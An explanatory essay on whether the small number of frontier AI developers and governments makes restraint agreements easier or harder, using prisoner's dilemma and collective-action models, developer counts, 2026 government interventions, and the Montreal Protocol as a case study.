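# Does the small number of frontier AI actors make cooperation easier or harder?

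## Why the number of actors might matter

A small number of companies and governments decide how fast the most capable AI systems improve. A frontier AI actor is a company or government that can build AI systems at or near the most capable level, or can stop others from building them. Some researchers want these actors to make a restraint agreement, a deal to slow, limit or set conditions on the development of more capable AI. Having so few parties could make such a deal easier or harder to reach and keep. Economists and international relations scholars have argued for decades about how group size affects cooperation, mostly in cartels, alliances and arms control, and their work supports both possibilities.

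At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers, agreed that they favoured slower AI development. Both also worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A toy example shows how two parties can want the same thing and fail to get it.

### Two developers decide whether to slow down

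Developers A and B each choose whether to slow down. Slowing down costs a developer 6 in delayed sales. Each slowdown also lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, a benefit worth 4 to A and 4 to B.

The lower risk is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the two standard criteria in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: one party's benefit leaves no less for the others, and nobody can exclude anyone. A stable climate meets both. A satellite network fails the second because its owner can refuse to connect people, and ocean fish fail the first because the fish one boat catches are no longer available to others.

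Each slowdown benefits the pair by 8, or 4 each, while the actor that slows down loses 6, so the pair is better off overall. But A alone would lose 6 to gain 4, so it does better to keep going and gain 4 from B's slowdown. This is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If B reasons the same way, neither slows down and neither gets the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats this as another form of the same problem, in which the incentives stop anyone from producing the good at all.

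The payoffs so far don't include the effects of competition between A and B. A developer that keeps going while the other slows down also gains customers, staff and technical lead at the other's expense. If this transfer is worth 4, the payoffs change as follows (A's comes first in each pair).

| What the developers do | Lower risk only | Lower risk plus the contest for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
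| A slows down, B keeps going | −2, 4 | −6, 8 |
| A keeps going, B slows down | 4, −2 | 8, −6 |
| Both keep going | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both columns are prisoner's dilemmas. Oye (1985) tells the story behind the name in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The police can convict two suspects only of a minor charge unless one of them talks. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve longer than if they had kept quiet. A situation is a prisoner's dilemma when the outcomes for each player rank in this order, from best to worst: deserting a partner who cooperates, cooperating together, deserting each other, and cooperating alone. The developers' payoffs follow this order both with and without the contest for the lead.

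If B slows down, A already gains 2 by keeping going, and the contest raises that gain to 6. The loss from slowing down alone grows in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise distinguishes free riding on others' safety investments from race dynamics, in which competitive pressure undermines safety directly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives an even bleaker account of a company pausing alone, in which it loses its place at the frontier and the world is no safer. On that view, A's slowdown does not bring the expected benefit of 4 if B keeps going, and A ends up at −10.

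Trust alone will not get A and B to slow down, because A would do better by keeping going even if it were certain that B would slow down. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out when trust does start to help. A company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given the chance that the other side cooperates too, is higher than its expected payoff from defecting. Suppose fines or lost contracts cut the payoff from defecting against a cooperating partner to 1. If only the lower risk is at stake, A should then slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. If the lead is at stake as well, A has to be about 86 per cent sure, and the penalty needed to cut the payoff to 1 is 7 instead of 3.

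The developers may also not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Oye repeats a warning that analysts should check whether the parties to a conflict had a common interest before asking why they failed to act on it. If both prefer racing to mutual restraint, he calls the game Deadlock, and there is nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that is Deadlock in any single round, because two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. But over the whole race, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, so players can expect more from mutual safety once the risk passes about 13 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent would therefore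 prefer mutual racing, while one that puts it at 30 per cent would prefer mutual restraint.

If A and B feared the race even more, they would face a third game. Suppose both valued an all-out race at −10 instead of 0. Each would then rather slow down alone, at −6, than race while the other races, but would still prefer that the other be the one to slow down. This game is called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

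All of these examples involve a single decision, but real developers interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues think one-round examples make the outlook seem too gloomy, because in repeated play a party can reward cooperation and punish desertion later. They caution that if AI progress is very fast, the contest may be closer to a single round.

### Four things AI actors might agree on

Frontier AI actors could cooperate on safety by agreeing to slow development, share safety research, report incidents to one another, or adopt common testing standards. These forms of cooperation require different sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes goods that people produce by giving up resources from goods that they produce by holding back, as when they limit pollution. Slowing development requires holding back, while the other three mostly require resources.

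Safety research looks like a textbook public good. A method that makes one developer's models safer can do the same for another's, and it does not wear out with use. Sometimes a developer will even pay for the research alone, without a treaty, because the resulting method saves it more than the work costs. But some safety research also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They list monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms among the work that a developer can separate from capability. They find it much harder to separate technical alignment research (work on making systems do what their developers intend), reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems. Sharing this second group of work also helps a rival build more capable models, so a government that worries more about the rival than about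 an accident will probably not share it.

Incident reports come closer to the pure case, because a developer that learns how someone else's system failed can check its own. The developer that reports may face embarrassment or a lawsuit, but it keeps its models, its pace and its lead. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a related step, in which a laboratory publishes its decisions and names who holds each power over them. A laboratory could do this "alone, next week, without anyone's agreement", since it would reveal how the laboratory governs itself and nothing about what its models can do.

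The parties may all prefer one common testing standard to several but disagree about which one, because each likes the test that suits its own systems. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Once they have settled on a place, neither gains by going elsewhere. Likewise, no party should gain by abandoning a common test that only measures systems. But if failing the test blocks a release, the standard becomes a form of restraint, and a developer that skips the test gains time on those that take it.

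Restraint requires an actor to stop advancing the capabilities it competes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one proposal for this, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres in the meantime. Gan's account of the incentives matches the right-hand column of the table. A country that holds back alone is exposed, both countries benefit if both hold back, and each is still tempted to advance in secret.

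Even holding back is hard to define, because a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable systems over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a historical trend in which the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed limit could, after two years, train a system that once required nine times as much computing power. The proposal therefore also restricts some research, which is easier to hide than computing power.

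The number of parties matters differently for incident reporting than for a pause. If one developer stays out of an incident-reporting scheme, the members lose little more than its reports, so three of four leading developers could still run a useful database. A developer that stays out of a pause can use the time to overtake the others, so if three of four pause, the only result may be that the fourth takes the lead. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) draws a similar distinction between lobbies, which nearly always welcome new members, and cartels, which one outsider can ruin.

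### Two expectations about small numbers

Cooperation might be easier when there are few parties. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the rest. Oye gives three reasons why larger numbers make cooperation harder. First, common interests are harder to find and bargains are harder to reach. Second, it is more likely that some party cares little about the future or cannot control its own agencies. Third, retaliation is less effective, because two parties can punish each other directly, while punishment in a larger group harms everyone and may end the whole arrangement. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, list the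 number of players as one of three main factors behind cooperation in world politics, along with common interests and the weight of the future. Gan applies this point to AI, arguing that a pause between the two leading powers would involve few players with a large shared stake. Monitoring between two powers also has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

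Having few actors might also make cooperation harder. If only a few parties are competing, each can hope for a large share of whatever the lead is worth, so each has more to gain by abandoning cooperation. Askell and colleagues expect close frontrunners to make cooperation harder for this reason, and because each can guess how tempted the other is. They grant that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. Blomquist and colleagues add that the states with the most advanced AI are the ones in strategic competition with each other. If a deal needs everyone, a single holdout, meaning a party that withholds its consent to get better terms, also has what Olson calls "extraordinary bargaining power". Either of two neighbours can stop a meadow from being drained, for example, whereas one farmer in a thousand cannot. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic,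 has described a version of this problem. According to *Who Can Say No?*, he says that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

### What to ask of a proposed agreement

Both expectations could be right about different agreements, or about different clauses of the same one. Someone judging a particular proposal can learn more by asking six narrower questions in this order.

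1. Whom must the agreement bind? A pause does little if it leaves out an actor that can reach the frontier without the others, so the count comes before everything else.
2. Who would act alone? One actor, or a small subgroup, may gain enough from the lower risk to bear the cost even if everyone else free rides. The size of the smallest such subgroup is k, and a low k takes some of the strain off the negotiations.
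3. What does leaving pay? In the example the answer was 2 without the contest for the lead and 6 with it. An actor that cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rivals, will put the figure higher still.
4. Does cheating show, and does it show early enough for the others to respond? A penalty of 7 deters nobody who expects to finish before the inspectors arrive.
5. Who can hold out? Any actor whose consent the deal requires can ask for a price, and some can ask for much more than others.
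6. Whom should the founders admit, and when? Each new member closes a gap through which someone could race ahead, and each also brings one more set of demands and one more programme to watch.

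## Counting the actors an agreement must bind

The first of the six questions is whom an agreement must bind. The usual answer for frontier AI is "a handful", which can mean one company, two governments, or fourteen or more developers, depending on what the agreement restrains and how long it lasts.

The number of actors an agreement must bind depends on the capability it restrains, for example scoring above today's best model on a named test. The count includes every actor that can reach that level now and any that could reach it before the agreement ends, because a ten-year deal has to cope with developers that may not exist yet. It leaves out any actor that another actor in the count can already control, as long as that control covers what the agreement restrains. A government that can stop its companies from training a model can sign for them on training, but the power to stop exports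 alone is not enough.

### Developers and suppliers in late 2026

The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes frontier development as mainly American and Chinese, and the distribution of computing power fits that description. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, while China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The memo argues that mid-sized states could reach the frontier by pooling their resources, which would add a third actor.

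There are more developers than states, and their number depends heavily on the capability threshold used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the leading models on its Intelligence Index as of 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, had 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. One developer meets a threshold of 58, two meet 55 and four meet 53. These counts are a little uncertain because the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, puts Kimi fourth on the same index, so a second US company may also have passed 55.

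Many more developers rank somewhat lower. Kimi also overtook models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Several others, such as Amazon, release open-weight models: they publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

| Layer | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
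| States with leading developers | 2 | United States, China |
| Leading US developers | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Chinese developers | at least 8 | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Xiaomi, Z.ai |
| Other developers, including open-weight ones | at least 3 | Amazon, Meta, Mistral |
| Suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines | 1 to 3 at many steps | Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |

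That makes at least fourteen developers, though several are well behind the leaders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international governance could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, because the cost of training would keep everyone else out.

The suppliers in the last row belong in the count because they can stop others from building frontier AI. Belfield found that many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips had only 1 to 3 companies. He compared this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate nuclear export controls. Each dual-use good on the group's list (one with both civilian and weapons uses) had 6 to 59 manufacturers.

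A chipmaker needs something from every step in its supply chain. Suppose a chain has three steps, with 3, 1 and 2 suppliers. The lone supplier at the second step can block a buyer without help from the other five. By contrast, if six manufacturers make a nuclear good, all six must refuse to sell it to block a purchase. Belfield therefore thinks that the United States and a few of its allies could withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse safety inspections. A register of who owns the chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

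But the suppliers can only control future chips. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. That argument is good while the frontier keeps moving, but much weaker during a pause, because a country that wanted to cheat would only have to pass a frontier that had stopped moving, and it could use the chips it already had. Chip controls also give the excluded country a reason to make its own. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments put this years if not decades away. China has since been encouraging its technology companies to rely more on domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, according to Business Today (2026).

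### Do companies count separately from their governments?

In June 2026 the US government forced an American developer to withdraw two models within hours. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer because it had no other way to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

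Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He also relays an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic maintained that the weakness was minor and that other public models could find the same software flaws. If Sacks is right, the government's order succeeded after a request had failed.

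OpenAI gave way without a public order. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, the company confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the executive order on vetting models before release, signed ten days before the Anthropic directive, made participation voluntary.

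These events are a good reason to count the leading US developers as part of the United States in an agreement about which models companies may release. They are a weaker reason for an agreement about training, because export controls apply when technology passes to foreigners and so are a poor fit for a company whose American employees train a model in an American data centre. Rozenshtein points out that a control on a model's weights would cover Anthropic's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Losing them could slow training considerably, but the company could continue.

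Even the power over access rests on uncertain law. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the directive restricted the models themselves without naming specific controlled outputs, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau does not treat potential access as a release. The administration's framework for reviewing new models is also hard to assess, because it was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the framework's coverage of models as one of the unknowns. To keep a promise to stop its companies from training larger models, the US government would probably need a new law or the companies' consent.

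The Chinese government has shown more control over its developers' staff and ownership. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Business Today reports that in April China directed Meta to reverse its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had already moved from China to Singapore. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes tighter financial supervision too, with the state planning commission instructing companies including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

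Beijing has been more hesitant about restricting the models themselves. In July it was considering limits on overseas access to the best ones and discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The draft rules that followed on 16 October were fairly mild. China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list and told companies to register transfers of these technologies immediately, before the rules are final. But the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, explain that open-source releases would get almost automatic licences. Serving a model to foreigners over the internet would fall outside the controls.

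DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

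None of these Chinese measures ordered a company to stop training a model. Still, a government that can keep a company's researchers in the country and unwind its sale could probably enforce a limit on training if it wanted one. It therefore makes sense to count Beijing and the Chinese developers as one actor in a deal that Beijing supports. If companies make an agreement without either government, each developer counts separately.

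### How quickly the count changes

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. The gap grows until the next release, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177.

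As Raschka acknowledges, these figures understate the leaders' advantage if the leaders have better models they haven't released. The choice of test also matters. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. According to 佘, the gap between the best open and closed models on the same firm's Intelligence Index shrank from 12 points to 3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. By early December it was back to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Moonshot would therefore have counted as a leader in October but might not have six weeks later.

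A developer can be behind on these indices and still matter to an agreement. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and judge Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue. If these models already have the dangerous capability that an agreement targets, their lower scores are no reason to leave their developers out.

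Followers may owe some of their speed to copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of discovering how to produce them. 佘 reports that US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have all acted against Chinese distillation or complained about it. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to original work on the model's architecture. 佘 thinks K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because Moonshot improved its model after US developers had tightened their defences. But according to Franzen, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July, so it isn't much of a test of what Moonshot could do from scratch under those defences.

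Copying should matter less during a pause, because it can help a follower match a model it can access but is much less useful for surpassing the best one. If an agreement stopped the leaders from releasing stronger models, followers would also stop getting better answers to copy. They could still use the models already public, so more of them would end up just below the limit.

Few organisations can keep paying for the leading training runs, but more can afford to reach any fixed level of ability as it gets cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, an increase of about 2.4 times a year. They expect the cost of the leading computing cluster to rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. Meanwhile, under the trend cited earlier, the computing power needed for a given ability falls to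 a third each year. If the price of computing power stayed the same, a system that cost $500 million to train in 2025 would cost about $19 million to reproduce in 2028. A developer with $100 million could then train five of them, but could pay for less than 2 per cent of that year's leading run.

The number of actors that can lead will probably fall while the number that can pass any fixed threshold rises, and restraint agreements usually set a fixed threshold. Over a five-year pause like Plan A's, the same trend would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 243, and the cost of a $6.6 billion training run would fall to about $27 million. Restrictions on research would slow the trend. Without them, an agreement that began with two governments would have to cover hundreds of companies and perhaps universities by the end.

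### A worked count

Suppose that on 3 December 2026 someone proposes a limit on developing models that reach a given score on the Progress Index. Three possible thresholds, taken from Raschka's figures, are the scores of Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model (368), Kimi K3.1 Pro (337) and Ergo (323). To keep the example small, it includes only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon.

The example assumes that OpenAI and Google are past 337 and will reach 368 within three months, because both tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the other index in October and Fable 5.1 had reached 337 by early September. It also assumes that Moonshot and Amazon take as long to match the leader as they did last time. Moonshot then reaches 368 by 5 February 2027 at the latest, 64 days after the proposal, and Amazon by 27 May. Amazon would reach 337 sooner, around 23 February, because its 175 days started when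 Anthropic reached that score, 93 days before the proposal.

| Threshold | Developers there on 3 December 2026 | Within three months | Within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 337 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 323 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The final step is to remove from the count the developers that a government can control. If the limit covers only the release of models, the United States can control the four US companies and China can control Moonshot. At 368, the United States could then enforce a two-month limit by itself, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. A six-month limit would also need China. If the limit covers training and the US government has no law to enforce it, a six-month agreement would have to bind the four US companies and the Chinese government.

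At the two lower thresholds, an agreement could still stop these five developers from building more such models, but it couldn't keep the capability limited to them, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are already public. The same would be true at 368 if Moonshot matched Fable 5.2 in February and published the weights. An agreement meant to keep that capability among a few actors would therefore have to include Moonshot, or Beijing on its behalf, from the beginning.

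The 1 in the top row is also a minimum. OpenAI or Google could already have an unreleased model above 368, in which case the proposal would need to bind two or three companies from the start. Public scores don't cover unreleased models, so whoever drafts the agreement would have to find out what the developers have not released.

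## Finding the smallest group that would gain from restraint

Even if an agreement has to bind only a few actors, each may prefer to wait for the others. The next step is to find out whether any actor would restrain itself alone and, if not, how many would have to restrain themselves together to gain from it. Olson worked out the test for a single actor.

### When one member pays the whole cost

Suppose a public good costs C and is worth V_g to the group as a whole. One member, i, gets a benefit of V_i, so its fraction of the group's gain is F_i = V_i / V_g. Olson's rule is that this member has reason to provide the good by itself if

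F_i > C / V_g

Multiplying both sides by V_g gives V_i > C, so the member pays if its own benefit is greater than the whole cost. The fractions make the effect of group size easier to see. Suppose a safety method costs 12 to develop and is worth 60 to the group, so C/V_g is 0.2. In a group of four equal members, each gets a quarter of the benefit, or 0.25, so any of them would pay. If six equal members split the same 60, each gets a sixth, or about 0.17, so none would pay.

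That example assumes that newcomers reduce everyone else's benefit, but with a pure public good they don't. If the four members gain 15 each and two more join with the same gain, the group's gain rises from 60 to 90. C/V_g falls to 0.13, and any member would still provide the good.

Olson sorted groups by this test. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to bear the whole burden alone. In an intermediate group, no member does, but the group is small enough that each notices whether the others contribute. A latent group is so large that nobody would notice if one member didn't contribute, so nobody contributes without a selective incentive, Olson's term for a reward or penalty that depends on what each member does.

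Frontier AI actors notice each other's releases and pauses, so they form either a privileged or an intermediate group. Olson thought it was impossible to predict in general what an intermediate group would do. If one member stops contributing, the burden on the rest increases, and they may stop too. A member might keep contributing to avoid this, or it might risk stopping. Even a privileged group can fail for a while if several members could each provide the good alone and each expects another to do it, though Olson doubted that they would all keep making this mistake.

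### Why the largest member pays most and still stops early

A member that passes the test also has to decide how much to provide. Suppose six developers can all use a monitoring tool, and each month of work on it is worth 24 to the group. The first month costs 1, the second 2, and so on, because the easy improvements come first. The group would do best to continue for 24 months, until a month's work cost as much as it was worth. But if the developers benefit equally, each gains only 4 from a month's work, and a developer paying alone would stop after four months.

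Inequality helps because a developer that gets more of the benefit will pay for more research. Suppose one large developer gets half of the benefit, or 12 for each month of research, while the other five get 2.4 each. The large developer would pay for 12 months, three times as much as before but half of what would be best for the group. It would spend 78 on research worth 144 to it. Each of the others would gain 28.8 without paying anything, and none would pay for a thirteenth month, which would cost 13 and bring it 2.4.

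Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The large developer can threaten to stop unless the others contribute, but they have little reason to believe the threat, because the large developer would lose 12 for each month it cut and each of the others would lose only 2.4. Olson's solution is for every member to pay for each additional month in proportion to what it gains. The large developer would then pay half, and it would support the work for the full 24 months.

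### Counting k instead of n

Two or three actors might gain from acting together even if none of them would act alone. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. He introduced k, the size of the smallest group that gains by acting together even if no one else joins.

Suppose there are six actors. Each one that restrains itself gives every actor, including itself, a benefit of 4, but loses c. If m actors restrain themselves, each of them ends up with 4m − c and each outsider with 4m. The table shows the results for three values of c, compared with 0 if nobody restrains itself.

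| Actors restraining themselves | Each outsider gets | Each restrained actor gets, c = 3 | c = 10 | c = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −6 | −18 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | −2 | −14 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 2 | −10 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 6 | −6 |
| 5 | 20 | 17 | 10 | −2 |
| 6 | – | 21 | 14 | 2 |

At a cost of 3, k is 1, so every actor gains from restraint whatever the others do, and there is no dilemma. At a cost of 10, k is 3, and at a cost of 22, k is 6. Six is a small group by most standards, but at that cost, if one of the six refuses, each of the others loses 2 instead of gaining 2.

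A group of k actors may not hold together even if its members would all gain from restraint. When restraint costs 10, each member of a group of three gets 2. A member that left would get 8 if the other two carried on, but they would then lose 2 each and would probably stop, leaving it with 0. Three actors who each promise to restrain themselves only while the other two do therefore have a reason to stay. This reason is weaker in a group of four. A member that leaves gets 12 instead of 6 if the other three continue, and they may well do so because they still gain.

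Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of student notes on Russell Hardin's *Collective Action* (1982), summarizes his objection to Olson, which is that whether a group is privileged depends on k and has no logical connection to n, the number of members. A group of two can have a k of 2, and a group of a hundred can have a k of 1. Small numbers still help in one way, because k can't be larger than n. If everyone has to join, six actors are easier to bring together than sixty.

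### When outsiders raise k

In the table, k would be the same with 600 actors as with six. Schelling compares this kind of case to shipowners who want a lighthouse. Once enough of them share the cost, it doesn't matter how many others use the light. But in whaling, if enough crews hunt without limits, the crews that show restraint can't gain from it, however many of them there are.

In another of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships are out at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their ships are out at any moment, and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them have to join to keep the total at 40.

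Incident reporting is more like the lighthouse, while a pause is more like whaling, because outsiders can use the time to get ahead. Suppose each actor that restrains itself gives up 10 and also loses 2 to every outsider. Then k rises from 3 to 4 in a group of six, and from 3 to 6 in a group of ten. As it gets cheaper to reach a fixed level of ability, more actors will reach it, so a pause will need more members to be worthwhile for those who join.

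A founding group can also be too large. Take a cost of 10 again, without the losses to outsiders, and suppose that three actors commit to restraint whatever the others do. The other three get 12 each as free riders but would get 14 each if they all joined, so they have a reason to form a second group, which could bring all six into restraint. If four actors commit at the start, the remaining two already get 16 each and would get only 14 by joining, so restraint may stop at four. This assumes that the founders cannot back out. If they could, they might threaten to do so unless the others joined.

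The same reasoning applies to hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. A dominant state can make k equal to 1, so its decline would seem to end the cooperation. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objects that this assumes the other states can't act collectively. In his models, a dominant power's decline can lead to a better result for the group and a fairer distribution.

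In the monitoring tool example, a few members can replace a dominant one. If the large developer shrinks until all six benefit equally, each acting alone would pay for only four months of work. But three of them together gain 12 a month, so they would pay for 12 months, as the large developer did, at 26 each instead of 78. Four together would pay for 16 months. They would first have to negotiate how to share the cost, which a dominant developer doesn't have to do.

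### Do larger groups really do worse?

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), challenge this with a model in which several groups compete for a prize, such as a government's budget. Each member of a larger group does less, but the group's total effort can be higher because it has more members.

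The result depends on how quickly the cost of an extra unit of effort rises as a member puts in more. If that cost rises by at least 1 per cent when a member's effort rises by 1 per cent, Esteban and Ray find that larger groups are more likely to win, even if the members have to divide the prize. If it rises by less, larger groups can still do better as long as enough of the prize is a public good for the members.

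To see why, suppose there are no rival groups and each unit of effort earns a group 24, which its members split equally. A member's first unit costs it 1, its second 4 and its third 9. With three members, each gets 8 from a unit and stops after two. With six members, each gets 4, which just covers the cost of a second unit, so each also stops after two. The group of six therefore produces 12 units and the group of three produces 6.

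This could apply to shared safety work, since six companies can probably lend ten engineers each more easily than one can spare sixty. It applies less well to a pause, because the frontier moves at the speed of the fastest developer, and six one-month delays don't add up to a six-month delay. Esteban and Ray also leave out members willing to supply the whole effort alone, so their model doesn't cover cases where k is 1.

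### A country that would have gained alone

The United States faced a k of 1 over the ozone layer. In 1974 two scientists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects the earth from harmful sunlight. Countries agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States had so much to lose that it would have gained from making the required cuts even if no other country made them. He concludes that the protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because key countries had reason to act anyway.

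Four months before countries signed the protocol, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated what the proposed controls were worth to Americans. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, reported that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 US deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. The council valued this at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, but with a much lower ratio of benefit to cost.

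These figures include the effects of other countries' cuts. But the gap is so large that American cuts alone would have paid for themselves with only 1 per cent of the benefit. They would very probably have achieved that, since the United States had used nearly half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. Its share fell after it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and some production might have moved abroad if it had acted alone again, as the chemical company DuPont warned. But neither seems likely to have cancelled 99 per cent of the benefit.

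The United States still had good reason to negotiate, because other countries' cuts would protect Americans too. When it began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its existing spray-can ban, at little or no extra cost to itself.

The case for acting alone also depended on what officials believed at the time. In 1982, members of the US delegation indicated that they would not have banned the spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982. Later evidence, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, made the danger look much worse, and substitutes made the cuts look cheaper. So k can change while the number of countries stays the same.

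The Kyoto Protocol on climate change looked much worse to the United States. Some of the most influential studies suggested that the country would lose even if every party complied. If those studies were right, adding partners would not have helped, and only different terms could have made the agreement worth joining.

### What an AI developer would do alone

Safety research that saves a developer more than it costs meets Olson's test, and publishing the results can bring further benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

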